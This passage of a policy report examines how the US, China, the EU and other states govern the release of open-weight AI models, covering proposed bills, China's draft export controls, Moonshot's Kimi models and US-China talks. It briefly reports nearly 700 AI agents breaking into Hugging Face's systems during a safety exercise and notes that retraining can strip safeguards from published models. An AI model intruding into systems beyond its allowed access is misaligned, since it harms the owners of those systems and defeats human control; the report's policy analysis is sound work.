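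Uren found the House report "a bit handwavy" about the specific dangers of using Chinese models. The report warned of risks that ordinary security tests might miss, but any AI system could carry such risks. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, argued in Semafor that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, so an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines need not send any data to China. The committees' better argument is the worry about long-term dependence on Chinese suppliers, which neither point answers. But that worry is a reason to want more American open models, and the committees accordingly recommended a national programme to build them, with public computing power and government customers.

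Such a programme could include a safety condition. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting laboratories from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Supporters of openness would probably accept this more readily than a ban.

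### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals all concern capability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. FRONTIER is the mildest and sets no binding federal standards. The sponsors' published summaries of FRONTIER and SAFE do not mention open weights, so the general rules would presumably apply to both open and closed models.

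General rules can still affect open-weight models differently. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which covers the July version of FRONTIER, lists the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident that the developer must report. It lists no such incident for a developer publishing the weights itself. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's deployment for up to 90 days at a time if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension would be useful before the weights were published but would achieve almost nothing afterwards.

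FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". This writes a marginal-risk test into law. The usual weakness of such a test is that a developer could defend its model by citing one that is already published, and here the published model might come from a Chinese company that had ignored the law.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. A developer cannot shut down copies it has given away. But the bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A developer that gave its model away could easily earn less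 than $500 million from it.

These bills will have somewhat better prospects in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, but Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. SAFE, the only one of the three main proposals with a Republican sponsor, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately. Most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. That is more than twice AISI's longest recent estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking.

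## China's draft export controls on advanced models

The Chinese government could stop a company in Beijing from publishing a dangerous model, while American law can do little to prevent it. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls that would cover the weights of the country's largest models. The draft would ban exports of some AI hacking systems, but companies could still publish most other models with little more than paperwork.

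### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and few people noticed it. *Kimi's Tightrope* (Graham Webster and Kevin Xu, 2026) says this poor reception led the company to publish the weights of later generations. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers there found that those models were cheap and good at coding.

Moonshot also lacks the computing power to serve everyone who wants its models. Within days of unveiling Kimi K3, it had to stop taking new subscriptions. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can spread well beyond what Moonshot could host. Some customers who would refuse to send confidential data to a Chinese company will run its model on their own servers.

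A company that publishes weights can still earn money from them. K3's licence lets businesses use the model internally for free, but a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell K3 as a cloud service. Webster and Xu point out that almost every cloud provider has more revenue than that.

The Chinese government encourages open release. Beijing's city government publicised K3 as the world's largest open-source language model, and Alex Colville (2026), an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls open-sourcing a key part of the leadership's AI strategy. Cheap models also help China present itself as a supplier of AI to developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body for sharing AI technology and writing common rules. The Commerce Ministry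 now promises to make exports between the organization's members easier. Under a norm against publishing weights, Chinese companies would therefore have to give up customers and their government some influence abroad.

Chinese institutions have recognised that people can misuse open models. The voluntary *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, warns that open base models can pass their faults on to other products and make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. The industry commitments of 2024 and the risk framework that Z.AI helped to write, which are also voluntary, cover open release too.

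### What Announcement 48 would control

The October draft, Announcement 48, would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of exports that China bans or licenses. Twenty-three of them concern AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, counts six proposed bans and 17 licensing requirements among the 23.

A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model if training it took at least 10²⁶ operations, it had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked in the global top ten. Core technology includes the weights, the source code, the architecture, important checkpoints (versions saved during training) and methods for training the model or running it faster.

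The figure of 10²⁶ operations also appears in American rules, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a Californian law. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it. The largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth as much.

The parameter threshold matters more for now, because of the way Chinese developers build their models. In a mixture-of-experts design, the model uses only a small part of its network for each piece of text. Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only about 104 billion at a time. Engineers often estimate the computation needed for training like this:

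operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. On this estimate, a model that activated all 2.8 trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 6 trillion tokens, while one that activated only 104 billion parameters would need about 160 trillion tokens. A limit on total parameters covers such a model even if little computation was used to train it. By ChinaTalk's count, four Chinese models had already passed two trillion parameters when the draft came out. But developers choose how many parameters to use, so they could stay just below the limit.

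The ranking test is much vaguer. It accepts rankings from "mainstream" testing organisations and large platforms, without naming any. The rankings can measure general ability, specialised skills, usage, training efficiency or safety, so a company might need a licence because its model was among the ten safest in the world, or because it was popular. Colville gives the example of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was then the most used model on OpenRouter. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the test uses a model's rank at the time of export, and a model that nobody has used yet may not have one.

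These thresholds measure how advanced or successful a model is, which is only loosely related to how much harm it could do. The draft deals with dangerous abilities in separate entries. One would ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to escape detection, if it met set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting technology for finding software flaws, which defenders also need, would require a licence. None of the AI entries that Akin lists covers help with biological weapons, although the biomedical part of the draft would ban exports of gain-of-function techniques for pathogens.

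### Whether a first upload counts as an export

In answers to reporters published with the draft, the Commerce Ministry explained that the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. The same large model would therefore face different rules depending on how foreigners access it.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
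| As a lightweight version on their own devices | Outside the controls |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | An export, which could get an automatic licence |
| By receiving the weights from the developer privately | An export that needs a licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Apparently an export, with an automatic licence |
| By downloading weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

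The ministry did not explicitly say that a first upload is an export, but its other statements strongly imply it. The exclusion for public technology covers K3, which anyone can already download, but it can hardly cover the first upload of a new model, whose weights are private until then. The ministry also listed open-sourcing among the exports that would qualify for automatic licences, and it would need no licence if it were not an export. In the 1990s, American officials also treated posting encryption code online as an export.

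The licensing rules are still a draft, but since 16 October companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists four cases that require registration: transferring ownership of the technology abroad, authorising its use abroad, giving a foreigner control of its owner, and any other case the ministry specifies. The list does not mention open-sourcing, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of authorising use abroad, and an open licence authorises use in every country. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing.

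Companies' actions are better evidence than the draft's wording. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) cites a 22 October report by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of China's state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed "open-sourcing and overseas licensing". Yuyuan Tantian did not specify which company had done which, or with what technology. Still, state media were presenting registration as a normal step before open release.

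Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro two days later, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. The model is well over the parameter threshold, and although Moonshot built it from K3, the new weights had not been public before. Moonshot therefore probably had to register before uploading them, but it isn't publicly known whether it did. When the model came out, Inc. Russia said it was unknown whether the new regime would apply to the weights, and in late November Akin still considered it unsettled which activities companies must register.

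Once the revised catalogue takes effect, a developer in Moonshot's position would need a licence. The ministry promises that exports could go ahead almost as soon as companies report them, but Colville points out that China has no procedure yet for automatic licences on technology. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days, a delay a developer could easily accept.

But automatic licences would not be available for banned technologies. If officials decided that a model's hacking abilities put it under the malicious-code entry, its developer could not lawfully publish it. This would be a legal ban on open release above a capability threshold, the strictest form a norm could take, but it would cover only hacking. The ban would also have a gap, because the exclusion for public technology also covers banned AI technologies. ChinaTalk warns that companies have a reason to publish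 models quickly, before the rules are final.

### Intellectual property, leverage and safety

Much of the draft appears to protect trade secrets. It covers chip designs and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, but it does not restrict online access, since people who use a model that way cannot see how it works. The registration rule on foreign control would cover deals like Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta signed the deal in December 2025, and a Chinese security review led to its reversal. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the catalogue needed updating partly to keep core technologies from leaving the country.

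Concern for intellectual property does not explain the treatment of open weights, because a government that mainly feared losing its companies' secrets would be unlikely to give automatic permission to publish them worldwide. The government might still want to protect the training code and data, which most of these companies keep private. Officials may not separate this aim from security. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech to a study session in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

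China has also used the catalogue as a bargaining tool. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. More recent additions have mostly been rare earths, magnets and batteries, which other countries depend on. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) interprets other controls from the same month, on products such as tunnel boring machines and dredging equipment, as a search for new sources of leverage. Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so now.

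The ministry denies that the controls target any country. The controls would give China less leverage than it has over rare earths. A factory that runs out of rare-earth magnets has to stop, but a company that has downloaded K3 can keep using it. China could withhold only later models, and customers who wanted something better than K3 could buy from an American company, though usually at a higher price. According to Inc. Russia, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro costs a fifth as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

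The ministry explained the proposed ban on safety grounds. According to the English version of its explanation published by Global Times, malicious-code technology could threaten China's security and that of humanity if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired it. This is close to the main argument against publishing dangerous weights. Governments can easily say such things without meaning them, but the ban would cost Chinese companies some sales, so it is better evidence that the concern is real.

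The rest of the draft gives safety less weight. It does not require developers to test large models for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. According to etnet, companies have to register information including the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value of the export. Etnet does not mention test results. A model that failed every safety test could apparently still get an automatic licence, unless one of the bans covered it.

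The three motives probably explain different entries. Safety best explains the ban on malicious code, and intellectual property best explains the rules on chip designs and company sales. Colville thinks the priority for large open models is monitoring, which fits both the registration rule and the automatic licences, but that the ministries could later use the same mechanism to delay, block or channel releases. This would give them leverage, whether or not they want it now. They could also make a licence depend on passing a safety test, which no American agency can currently require of Moonshot.

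### Moonshot's own limit on hacking

When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, it said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning exercises. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

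This is some of the best evidence that a Chinese developer accepts a limit on open release. Moonshot deliberately reduced a capability of its flagship model, measured the loss, and stated a general principle that others can hold it to. The announcement came eight days after the draft controls, so Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid the proposed ban. It could have anticipated the ban, because officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies about it.

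The limit is loose, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3. The British and American institutes gave K3 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit browser flaws, and Moonshot reported 74.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro. The two set-ups may differ, so the gain could be smaller than it looks. Three leading American models scored between 83 and 100 in Moonshot's table, published in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. If "absolute frontier" includes closed models, Moonshot could keep publishing stronger hacking models as long as some American company stayed ahead. Most criminals can download K3.1 Pro but cannot use those American models without their filters.

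Users could also retrain K3.1 Pro on the missing material, as researchers did with a genome model trained without viral data. A competing model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had also scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's internal test, at 85.7. Moonshot gave up some performance without any assurance that DeepSeek would do the same.

### The wait for the final catalogue

The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended the proposal against foreign criticism and repeated that most AI technologies would remain free to export. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed, though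 the law firm seems to have written it while the consultation was open. Until the catalogue takes effect, companies have to register but do not need the new licences.

Chinese laboratories have shown few signs of retreating from open release. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek open-sourced DeepInfer, a system that makes models cheaper to run. Colville thinks DeepInfer might count as a restricted technology. Lawyers quoted by Yuyuan Tantian said the ministries had adjusted the draft over several months and adopted a number of suggestions from companies, which may help explain why the companies have complained so little in public.

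American controls are a bigger obstacle to the next Chinese models. Moonshot rents computing on advanced American chips in foreign data centres, and since 19 November the United States has required licences for large amounts of it. *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Moonshot fears the gap between its major releases will grow from six months to a year or more, and that Kimi K4 will not arrive until mid-2027. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, in November, but may now not release it until early 2027 or later.

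The shortage of computing power that delays these models also gives their developers more reason to publish the weights. If Moonshot cannot rent enough chips to serve its customers, it will depend even more on other companies to run Kimi.

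## Talks between governments and the position of other states

The United States and China can each stop releases that the other cannot, so a norm on publishing model weights would probably need the support of both. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither government has published a text limiting the release of model weights.

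### The three summits of 2026

| Meeting | What the two sides announced on AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | A dialogue between the two governments | Its topics, members and dates |
| Washington, late September | Talks on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | Which incidents to report |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | By the American account, human involvement in major military decisions | What counts as involvement |

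Before the Beijing summit, the US and Chinese governments were considering regular talks on models behaving unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Daily Signal. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who confirmed the dialogue but did not name any topic.

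Bessent's aim, taken literally, would rule out publishing the weights of powerful models, because criminals could download them too. He may have been thinking of theft, or of closed models like Mythos. The American government exempted open-weight models from its own testing framework less than three months later.

The dialogue started slowly. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but in mid-July, about nine weeks after the summit, commentators were still discussing whom each side should send to the first meeting. Officials discussed AI shortly before the September summit, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid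 and constructive.

The September agreement is only a few sentences long, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions. They match closely, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The governments plan to "exchange views on risks and benefits" in a dialogue whose next round is in November, and to handle incidents through a separate channel. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

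Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In a recent example, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents.

A channel of this kind suits closed models better than open ones. OpenAI can investigate its own agents and switch them off, but if someone attacks a hospital with a downloaded model, the developer may never hear about it, and warning the other government does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Advance notice that a company was about to publish an unusually capable model would be more useful, but neither government has announced such an arrangement.

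Trump made clear after the September summit that he would not slow American development or share much with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They do not appear to have published anything from such an exchange. A norm based on dangerous capabilities needs an agreed way to measure them, so common test methods would help. But a government can share its methods without promising to block a model that fails.

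Nine days later, in a speech to the APEC summit in Shenzhen, separate from his meeting with Xi, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. He also said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). The speech left room for a bilateral understanding with China, but little for a treaty with an international inspectorate.

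The only new result from the Shenzhen talks concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned only preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control.

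In the same interview, Bessent said the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That is a reason to build better closed models, and it does not involve asking Chinese companies to publish less. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

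### Loke and Casper's case for starting with open weights

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China after the Beijing summit that open-weight models are an unusually good subject for cooperation. Loke studies Chinese AI policy, and Casper is the computer scientist who led the work on open technical problems in managing these models.

Their main argument is that promises about open-weight models are easier to verify. Checking a promise about a closed model takes either trust or special arrangements for access, and the two governments have little of either. Researchers anywhere can download an open-weight model and test whether it meets an agreed standard.

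Loke and Casper also think the two governments have similar interests in open models. Both have official policies that promote them, and an accident or attack involving one such model could turn the public against all of them. Both governments have also started looking for faults in the models. China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-affiliated think tank tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. Neither country can keep the other's models out. China blocks Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies' models account for 41 per cent of downloads from the site.

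Loke and Casper propose starting with a working group of technical and policy experts. If that went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models, and perhaps eventually agree on capabilities that no developer should release in either open or closed models.

The problem with the verification argument is that outsiders can freely inspect an open-weight model only once its weights are public, when nobody can recall it. Even the industry's open letter in defence of open weights acknowledges that the original developer has lost control by then. A nuclear inspector who finds plutonium missing may still have months before anyone can turn it into a bomb, but an evaluator who finds that a published model can help design a virus learns this no earlier than everyone else.

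Inspection after release can still reveal that a developer promised safeguards and did not build them, which gives other governments reason to be warier of its next model. It also gives an early indication of what that model might do, since developers usually build on their previous work.

Some of the inspection could take place before the weights are published, as it did with Kimi K3. Moonshot offered the model through its own service for 11 days before publishing the weights, and the British and American institutes tested it in that time. A shared standard could require a longer interval and better access, so that evaluators could also retrain the model as an attacker would. After publication, anyone could repeat the tests on the weights and check whether the developer had submitted the same model, which would make cheating easier to detect. This would preserve much of Loke and Casper's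 argument, but the developer would have to cooperate before release, and someone would need the power to stop the release if the results were bad. China could use its licensing system to stop Chinese companies, but the American government has no comparable permanent power over American open-weight developers.

A standard for open models would also affect China more than the United States, because the best Chinese models are mostly open and the best American ones are mostly closed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, support joint research on making open models more secure but warn against using the talks to press China to restrict them. They expect Beijing would see such pressure as a disguised attempt to hold back its companies. During the May summit, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai similarly cautioned against using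 AI security as an all-purpose reason to treat open-source models as a security matter. Loke and Casper acknowledge that either side might be tempted to use safety standards against the other.

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to avoid bargaining. Each government would explain how it tests models and reduces their risks, and each would decide for its own reasons to adopt whatever it found useful. They cite the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a position each side would have favoured even if the other had not. For now, they do not think the talks should aim even for shared norms.

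The summits' approach works less well for open weights than for nuclear command. A government that keeps humans in charge of its missiles is safer whatever its rival does, but it gains much less by stopping its companies from publishing a model if the rival's companies publish a similar one.

### Europe's rules for open models

The European Union has gone further than either power in writing law for open models. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates them more lightly unless they are very capable. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

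Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify as "free and open-source" if it requires some users to get separate commercial permission. Kimi K3's licence would therefore probably not qualify, because it has separate terms for larger companies that sell the model as a service.

Developers lose the exemption if their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft export controls, so it covers many more models. By the usual estimate, a model built like Kimi K3.1 Pro reaches it after about 16 trillion tokens of training text, less than half of the roughly 36 trillion that Alibaba used to train its Qwen3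 models.

The developer of a model above the threshold must test it, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act does not forbid the developer to publish the weights. A voluntary Code of Practice, issued in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to put a model on the market only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and normally to report to the EU's AI Office first. They must also build safeguards that withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model.

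That last condition is hard for anyone who publishes weights to meet. If enough retraining can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues hold, the developer has to show that the model's risks would be acceptable without its safeguards. OpenAI tried to show this for gpt-oss. The European rules therefore come close to making the testing norm law, but the company still decides what risk is acceptable. Özcan and colleagues propose a closer link between testing and release, with tiers in which demonstrated safety determines how open a model may be.

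Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled, but this would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the open-weight developer Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, although the Act still applies to it, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The Act covers foreign companies that offer models in Europe, but a fine may not deter a company that gives its weights away and earns little there.

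### Countries that build on other people's models

Most governments have no leading AI laboratory to restrain. Many want open models because the alternatives are to pay an American company for access or to train a model themselves. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and developers have disclosed how they built 40 of them. Of those 40 projects, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch, and four did both.

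Developers increasingly build on Chinese open-weight models. In South Korea, 49.3 per cent of the models that developers published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 had a Chinese base, up from 1.2 per cent in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026). Another 35.9 per cent had an American base and 14.9 per cent a Korean one. Price is part of the attraction, though the price for a given amount of output overstates the saving. By that measure, Chinese models cost about a thirty-fourth as much as comparable top models, but completing a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, costs about a quarter as much.

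Singapore's government funds SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. Ho (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* that the project has replaced Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen as a base. Japanese companies such as ABEJA and ELYZA have also adapted Qwen to Japanese. Japan's government wants more independence from both the United States and China. In July it was offering Japanese technology to other countries because it feared foreign restrictions on software, according to South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026).

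The June export controls on Anthropic's models had recently given grounds for that fear. The American government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July that only approved American users could use the more capable Mythos 5. Open release is irreversible, which makes it dangerous but also valuable to a country that depends on foreign technology, because no foreign government can cut off a model whose weights are already on a server in Tokyo or Singapore.

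Open weights reduce other countries' dependence on China but do not end it. Lawfare compares open models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold in Africa. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over a network it could not do without. Beijing could still withhold later models, which Thorbecke thinks could hurt start-ups and research institutions abroad even more than the Chinese AI industry.

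These countries have an interest in safety too. Small companies with weak defences are the kind of target that K3 could attack unaided, and a poorer state has less money to repair the damage or contain an epidemic. These countries also don't need access to every possible model. An industry official told The Korea Times that Korean developers mostly used Chinese models for lightweight experiments and everyday work. A norm that covered only the few most dangerous models would allow nearly all of this work to continue, at least until ordinary models became equally capable.

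The harder objection is about fairness. If the United States and China kept powerful closed models for themselves and stopped everyone from publishing equivalents, other countries would have reason to compare this to the nuclear treaty's division between states that may have the weapons and states that may not. India never accepted that division, and it has also avoided committing to one side on AI. Wide access to the technology was the theme of the international AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. In November, it joined the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and five other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies. The declaration is mainly about trusted supply chains and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. India and the others can support controls on technology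 going to China while their own developers download Chinese models.

### What summits and the United Nations have endorsed

The first AI summit addressed the concern behind a norm against open release most directly. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, agreed with the European Union that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not agree on any rule about releasing model weights. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the emphasis had moved to access and economic growth. China and India were among about 60 signatories of the final statement, while the United States and Britain declined to sign.

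United Nations members have endorsed open models more directly. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, they counted open AI models among "digital public goods" and promised to help develop and spread safe and secure ones. When the General Assembly set up a global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, it included the development of open models among the topics. Governments that oppose limits on release can therefore quote agreed UN language, while those that want limits can point to the words "safe and secure", which the members have not defined for published weights.

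## What stands in the way of a norm

Scientists, companies and governments have often tried to hold back dangerous knowledge, and the attempts that failed ran into much the same difficulties.

| Case | Did the field agree about the danger? | Who could break ranks | What holding back cost, or would have cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | No | A few laboratories in several countries | Credit and research money | One refusal ended the plan |
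| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Largely | A few laboratories | About seven months' delay | The pause held |
| Encryption exports, 1990s | No | Any programmer | Foreign customers | The government gave up |
| GPT-2, 2019 | No | At least five other groups | Very little | Held for nine months |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | No | A handful of developers | Users and income | Moonshot published |

The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work had an easier task than people who campaign for a norm against releasing dangerous model weights. Developers of open-weight models disagree about the danger, any of them can publish alone, and several rely on publishing to find customers. Campaigners also have to answer suspicions about their motives and persuade a profession that values openness.

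### Measuring the added harm

People often disagree about a release because they are comparing it with different things. The idea of marginal risk is meant to fix the comparison, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned it into a method. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would do what with the model.
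2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of how much the release adds to the risk.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Another model probably adds little to the threat of scam emails, because criminals can already write these or get them from other models, and email filters already catch many. For a biological weapon, the second and fourth steps are much harder, because attacks are rare and nobody can run a realistic experiment. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse, and found too little evidence to say how much open models added to what older technology allowed. They also found that many disputes arose because researchers had studied different steps. Two years later, Casper and colleagues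 still thought it unclear how much risk open-weight models would add compared with closed ones.

The method's main weakness is that the baseline moves, which better evidence would not fix. If ten releases in a row each raise the yearly risk of a serious attack by 5 per cent over its previous level, every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, but the risk will have risen by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, would also work, though a developer would then be held responsible for risks that its competitors had created.

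In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) think researchers should disregard the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the right question for people writing a norm, since a norm applies to everyone. It is less useful to a company deciding alone, because its competitors may publish even if it doesn't.

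### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that attackers gain from a publication if they can use the knowledge and could not have got it otherwise. The people who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Published weights help people who could never have paid to train the model. Defenders gain from a publication if they learn something new from it, a remedy exists, and they can spread that remedy easily.

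These conditions vary a lot between fields. Software flaws are usually quick to patch, but when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. Some viruses, such as HIV, still had no vaccine after decades of work. A centrifuge design helps a country make a nuclear bomb but does not help neighbouring countries protect themselves from one.

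Shevlane and Dafoe expected misuse of AI to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because many attacks would exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can remove people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not consider benefits of publication other than security, such as economic growth, and they were writing when the main worry was machine-written text.

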